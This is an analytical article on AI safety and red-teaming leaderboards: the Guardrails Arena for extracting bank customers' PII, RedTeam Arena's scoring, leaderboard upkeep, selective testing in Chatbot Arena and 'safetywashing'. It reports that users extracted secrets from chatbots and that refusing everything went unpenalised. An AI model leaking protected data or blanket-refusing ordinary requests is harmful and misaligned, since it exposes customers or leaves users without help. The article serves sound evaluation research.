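On the arena's page, Lighthouz AI wrote that businesses had widely adopted guardrails, but that anecdotal evidence suggested people could get around even the best of them fairly easily. The company wanted to test guardrails systematically and to establish "the trusted benchmark for AI chatbot security, privacy, and guardrails". It contrasted its arena with Chatbot Arena, where visitors talk about anything and vote for the reply they prefer. Visitors to the Guardrails Arena were all asked to extract secrets, and they voted on whether the chatbots had revealed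 them.

According to the app's source code, each round starts with the app randomly picking two systems and a system prompt for them. It presents the systems as customer service chatbots for an invented bank, "XYZ001". Both chatbots have access to customers' personally identifiable information (PII), including names, addresses, Social Security numbers and account balances. The visitor sees neither the names of the systems nor the customer records.

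The visitor types a message, and the app sends it to both chatbots and shows their replies side by side. Four voting buttons appear after the first replies: "A is secure", "B is secure", "Both are secure" and "Both are unsecure". The visitor can vote immediately or send more messages first. After the vote, the app names the two chatbots and closes the conversation.

Visitors to this arena could not always tell whether an attack had worked, though Fourrier thought crowds could handle red teaming because the outcome is clear. A chatbot might invent an account number, and a visitor who could not see the real records could not tell it from a leak. The app saved each conversation on Lighthouz AI's server without sending the system prompt along with it, which would make the votes harder to check later. Visitors could also change the models' settings, including the randomness of replies, so two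 people might test the same system under different conditions.

A vote also applied to the whole system, so if a chatbot did not reveal its secrets, either the underlying model or the guardrail might have been responsible. Testing the same model with several guardrails, and with none, would help separate their effects.

The arena also didn't penalize over-refusal. A bank chatbot that refused to discuss anything would be perfectly secure, and users didn't vote on whether it could help an ordinary customer.

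### From votes to Elo ratings

Lighthouz AI planned to rank the systems by Elo rating once it had enough votes. In an Elo system, each contest moves the two ratings according to how surprising the result is:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and usually 0.5 for a tie. The expected result is the share of wins predicted from the rating gap, as in Chatbot Arena. K sets how far a single contest can move a rating.

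Suppose two chatbots, A and B, both start at 1000, with K = 32. Each has an expected result of 0.5. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and rises to 1016, while B falls to 984. If A beats B again, it gains only about 14.5 points, because it is now the slight favorite.

The app's leaderboard tab did not give a value for K or explain how the two "both" votes would count. The simplest choice would be to treat them as ties, with these effects on two chatbots rated 1000:

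| Vote | Did A leak? | Did B leak? | Change in A's rating | Change in B's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is secure | No | Yes | +16 | −16 |
| B is secure | Yes | No | −16 | +16 |
| Both are secure | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Both are unsecure | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The last two votes mean opposite things to a bank but have the same effect on the ratings. If A leaks in a share a of its rounds and B in a share b, independently of each other, A's average result is 0.5 + (b − a)/2, which depends only on the difference between the two shares. A's average result is 0.55, a lead of about 35 points, whether A leaks in 1% of rounds and B in 11%, or A leaks in 89% and B in 99%. A bank could reasonably consider the first pair of chatbots but should not use either chatbot in the second.

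Lighthouz AI could easily have fixed this, because each vote records a separate result for each chatbot. It could have published the percentage of rounds in which each chatbot leaked, alongside its Elo rating or instead of it.

Even that percentage would depend on the attackers' skill. Both chatbots in a round face the same visitor, so an unskilled visitor makes both look secure without favoring either. If skilled attackers got secrets from A in 10% of rounds and from B in 50%, A would lead by about 147 Elo points. If beginners succeeded a tenth as often, in 1% and 5% of rounds, the lead would shrink to about 14 points and both systems would appear fairly safe.

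LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, took the attacker's skill into account in RedTeam Arena, which it launched that September. In *RedTeam Arena*, Angelopoulos, Vivona and colleagues treat each round as a contest that a player either wins or loses against a combination of model and prompt. Under ordinary Elo scoring with K = 32, a model rated 1000 would lose about 24 points if beaten by a beginner rated 800 but only about 3 if beaten by an expert rated 1400, because the expert was expected to win.

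Angelopoulos and colleagues found that rating every combination separately would take too many rounds, since 10 models and 100 prompts, for example, make 1,000 combinations. They instead estimate one number for each player, one for each model and one for each prompt, so the same example needs only 110 numbers besides those for the players. A model then gets less credit for resisting a weak player or an especially difficult prompt.

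This method requires recognizing players from one round to the next. The Guardrails Arena did not ask visitors to log in, but it recorded their IP addresses, which could have served as a rough substitute.

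## Attention, upkeep and later research, April 2024 to 2026

All four leaderboards were far less popular than the general rankings. People with a Hub account can like Spaces and upvote blog posts. The table gives dated counts of likes and upvotes, taken from the Spaces' pages and the builders' Hugging Face profiles, including those of Bo Li, Steve Li and Rohan Karan.

| Leaderboard | Upvotes on launch post | Likes, earlier count | Likes, latest count |
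|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Safety | 5 (April 2025) | 81 (July 2024) | 94 (autumn 2025) |
| Hallucinations | 26 (April 2025) | 120 (later in 2024) | 144 (March 2026) |
| Red-Teaming Resistance | 7 (July 2024) | 28 (May 2024) | 41 (February 2025) |
| Chatbot Guardrails Arena | 4 (December 2024) | 64 (December 2024) | 63 (May 2025) |

Around August 2024, the Open LLM Leaderboard had some 11,000 likes and Chatbot Arena's ranking had 3,330, according to the Hub user OliP's list in *Leading Leaderboards*. The LLM Safety Leaderboard had about 80. Other specialist rankings on OliP's list had similar counts, such as 101 for BigCodeBench, which tests programming, and 67 for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use software tools. The safety leaderboards were about as popular as these, so their low counts may have more to do with a narrow subject than with indifference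 to safety.

### What the counts miss

Likes are a poor guide to how many people used a leaderboard. The Open LLM Leaderboard had several million visitors by mid-2024, so fewer than one in 100 can have liked it. The builders' own likes also matter when a leaderboard has only a few. Bo Li, Steve Li of Haize Labs and Rohan Karan of Lighthouz AI had each liked their own team's Space.

Spaces also keep gaining likes after work on them stops. The Hallucinations Leaderboard gained 24 likes between 2024 and March 2026, although its team last changed the Space in June 2024.

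In July 2024 the DecodingTrust dataset had 15 likes and about 5,870 downloads. That December, a small set of finance questions from Lighthouz AI had 9 likes and 90 downloads. DecodingTrust had fewer than twice as many likes but about 65 times as many downloads.

Researchers could also use a leaderboard's test questions without visiting its page, as Zhan and colleagues did with prompts that very likely came from Haize Labs.

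The January leaderboards got some favorable press. *New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, called such rankings "a huge service to the AI community" and said they counter cherry-picked results. It predicted that they would give developers clear goals and that new rules in Europe and the US would add to the pressure. It did not mention the misleading high scores that the Hallucinations Leaderboard's own builders had disclosed.

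### What became of the Spaces

The LLM Safety Leaderboard was still running in autumn 2025, according to the Secure Learning Lab's page on the Hub. Its upkeep had been patchy. The code history of the lab's account, AI-Secure, has no changes between February 6 and late June 2024. On May 20, a user named zhiminy reported an outage in *The leaderboard is down now*. Fourrier edited the Space's description in July. The Space was running again by November, but the report still had no visible reply. On November 22, a member of the lab improved error handling in the submission code.

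Zhao and colleagues found that applying a filter on this leaderboard made some models disappear, including Claude 2.0 and a version of GPT-3.5, and that removing the filter did not bring them back. The dates of code changes don't show when the lab last tested a model, because a Hub leaderboard normally keeps its scores in a separate dataset.

The Hallucinations Leaderboard had crashed by March 2026, according to Hugging Face's *hallucinations-leaderboard*. The error log shows that the program failed while loading the queue of submitted models, and that its restart request to the Hub then timed out. Such a fault can be temporary, and restarting the Space by hand might have fixed it.

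Haize Labs made only six changes to its Space, the last in about May 2024. The Space was still running in February 2025, but it only displayed a site hosted elsewhere, so this is weak evidence that the ranking itself still worked. In April 2024, zhiminy (2024) asked whether there was a paper or report about the leaderboard, and the question had no visible reply ten months later.

The Chatbot Guardrails Arena started with more activity. The Hugging Face page *Srijan Kumar* lists discussions Kumar joined in the arena's first weeks, in which users reported getting secrets out of Gemini Pro and attacking a Mixtral model protected by Llama Guard, a filter from Meta. The arena was still running in December 2024, but by May 2025 its page, Lighthouz AI's *guardrails-arena* (2024), showed a runtime error.

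In July 2025 the arena's source code on Hugging Face still included a message that there would be a ranking "once enough votes are collected". Lighthouz AI had disabled a line of the code that would have loaded the rankings.

Collecting enough votes would have been hard for a small site. If two chatbots are equally secure and every vote picks a winner, there is about a one-in-20 chance that one of them will win at least 60% of 100 votes, which would look like a lead of 70 Elo points. With 1,000 votes, there is about the same chance that one will win at least 53%, which would look like a lead of about 21 points.

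These problems were common on the Hub. Zhao and colleagues found 135 leaderboards there with runtime errors, and only six of the 180 Hub leaderboards they studied had more than one major release. They started 651 discussions on Hub leaderboards and got 263 replies. The user zhiminy is probably Zhimin Zhao, the study's first author, so the unanswered questions above may be among the 388 discussions that got no reply.

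Some leaderboards did have someone monitoring them. In the discussion *Leaderboard is down again*, a user, JunzhengWu, reported a runtime error on the leaderboard for GAIA, a test of AI assistants. Fourrier replied that it should be working and closed the discussion.

### The builders move on

Lighthouz AI moved from chatbot security to freight software. *Lighthouz AI*, a page by Y Combinator, the startup investor that took the company into its summer 2024 program, describes software that checks carriers' bills, sends invoices and chases payments for freight brokers. Kumar is still chief executive, and the company has eight employees. The company says that 70% to 85% of its customers' emails no longer need a person to handle them. The arena for bank chatbots would do little to sell this software, which probably helps explain why nobody repaired the arena.

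Haize Labs kept working on AI testing until Beacon Software, a Toronto company that buys software businesses, acquired it for an undisclosed sum. Beacon announced the deal on September 17, 2026. Dina reports that the team became Beacon's applied AI research group, with Leonard Tang as vice president of AI research, and that Steve Li moved with him. The group's first priority is AI infrastructure that Beacon's 45 software companies can share, rather than public comparisons of models. Those companies' customers range from campgrounds to construction firms.

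Bo Li's group stayed closest to its original subject. In July 2024 it released MMDT Radar, a Space that produces visual reports on model performance. It and an older DecodingTrust demonstration were still running in autumn 2025.

### Why Vectara's leaderboard lasted

Vectara, whose guest post had described how to copy Hugging Face's template, continued to maintain its hallucination leaderboard. SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara* describes a test in which models summarize 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, and says Vectara updates the results regularly. Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard* counted 2,706 GitHub stars (similar to likes) for the project's code. By then Vectara had replaced its original ranking with one that used HHEM-2.1, a newer version of its detector, and it has since redesigned the test.

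The leaderboard reports the answer rate and average summary length alongside the hallucination rate. A model that declines to summarize difficult documents would have a low answer rate, even if it rarely hallucinates. The Hallucinations Leaderboard's self-consistency test had no such check, so a model that returned empty answers ranked first.

Several differences probably helped Vectara's leaderboard last. It had one task and one automatic judge, while the Hallucinations Leaderboard had to maintain seven kinds of tests. It could call models on their makers' servers, and its documents were short, whereas DecodingTrust was expensive to run on closed models. Vectara also published results in its code repository, so they did not depend entirely on a Space staying up.

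Vectara also had a business reason to keep updating its leaderboard, since each update demonstrated its own detector. That can't fully explain why it continued, because Haize Labs and Lighthouz AI also had products to promote. But Lighthouz AI changed its product, while Vectara's leaderboard remained useful advertising. The drawback is that Vectara controls the judge, and scores from before and after a change to the detector aren't directly comparable.

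### Later leaderboards

Hugging Face archived its own Open LLM Leaderboard in 2025. In 2026 it launched Community Evals, which lets people attach benchmark results to models' pages on the Hub, so a benchmark's maker no longer has to run a separate program to display scores. But results can again come from different people using different setups, the problem the Open LLM Leaderboard had tried to solve.

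Outside teams kept making safety leaderboards on the Hub. CircleGuardBench, from the company White Circle, tests the filters that moderate the inputs and outputs of language models. By April 2026, its launch article had 60 upvotes, more than the four earlier posts combined, but its Space had only 28 likes, according to Hugging Face's Igor Iunash.

Other leaderboards drew even less attention. In June 2026, one from Singapore's GovTech, covering safety, robustness and fairness, had 6 likes. Another, from OpenSafetyLab, had 8 and was asleep, as the Hub puts Spaces to sleep when they have had no recent visitors. Hugging Face's template was still in use in March 2026, when *guardbench-leaderboard*, another ranking of guardrails, was running. A Hub user, AmenRa, had built it from the template.

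FAR.AI, a research organization, published its ranking on its own site instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This cost reflects the attacker's cheapest option, which an average attack success rate does not.

### Selective testing in Chatbot Arena

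Companies cared enough about their rank on the most popular leaderboards to work on improving it, a problem that small leaderboards mostly avoided. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena contests and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

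This raises scores even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the higher score of two equally good versions will be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by submitting the same small model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. A company could gain those 17 points by keeping the higher score and discarding the lower one. The gap is within the margin of error, about 20 points for each score, so it does not show that the Arena miscounted. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

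Companies with more models in the Arena also received more of its data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. To test the effect of this data, they trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. The version trained without Arena data had a win rate of 23.5% on a related automated test, compared with 49.9% for the version whose training mix was 70% Arena data. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the Arena, but they disclose this and base much of their analysis on public data.

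*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on private evaluators, likewise warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular in Chatbot Arena.

Little of this applies to the Guardrails Arena, because Lighthouz AI chose the systems itself and had published no ranking that a company could try to climb. The January leaderboards were easier to game in one respect. Their tests were public, so any developer could run them privately on 27 versions of a model and submit the best, without special access. There is no sign that anyone did, and so few people followed the leaderboards that there was little to gain.

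### Safety scores that track general ability

A leaderboard can mislead people about progress on safety even when its submissions are honest. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and converted them to a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

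The next step was to compare each model's rank on capability with its rank on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, assuming no ties. If four models finish in the same order on both tests except that the last two swap places, the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

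About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability, including tests of truthfulness and tests of robustness that give every model the same altered text. Bias tests and attacks that adapt to the model tracked it much less. Chatbot Arena, which some people treat as a test of alignment with human preferences, had a 62.1% correlation with capability. Developers can improve their scores on benchmarks that closely track capability just by making a bigger model, then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

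This criticism fits the Hallucinations Leaderboard best. It included TruthfulQA, and its scores rose with model size. Those scores could still help someone choose an accurate model, but a higher score was weak evidence that the developer had done any separate work on safety.

The LLM Safety Leaderboard's tests of accuracy on altered text resemble tests whose scores track capability, but it also tested bias, and GPT-4 did worse overall than the less capable GPT-3.5. The closest evidence for the Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard comes from HarmBench, where larger models in the same family were not consistently harder to attack. This suggests the leaderboard's ranking was not simply a ranking of capability, although Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.
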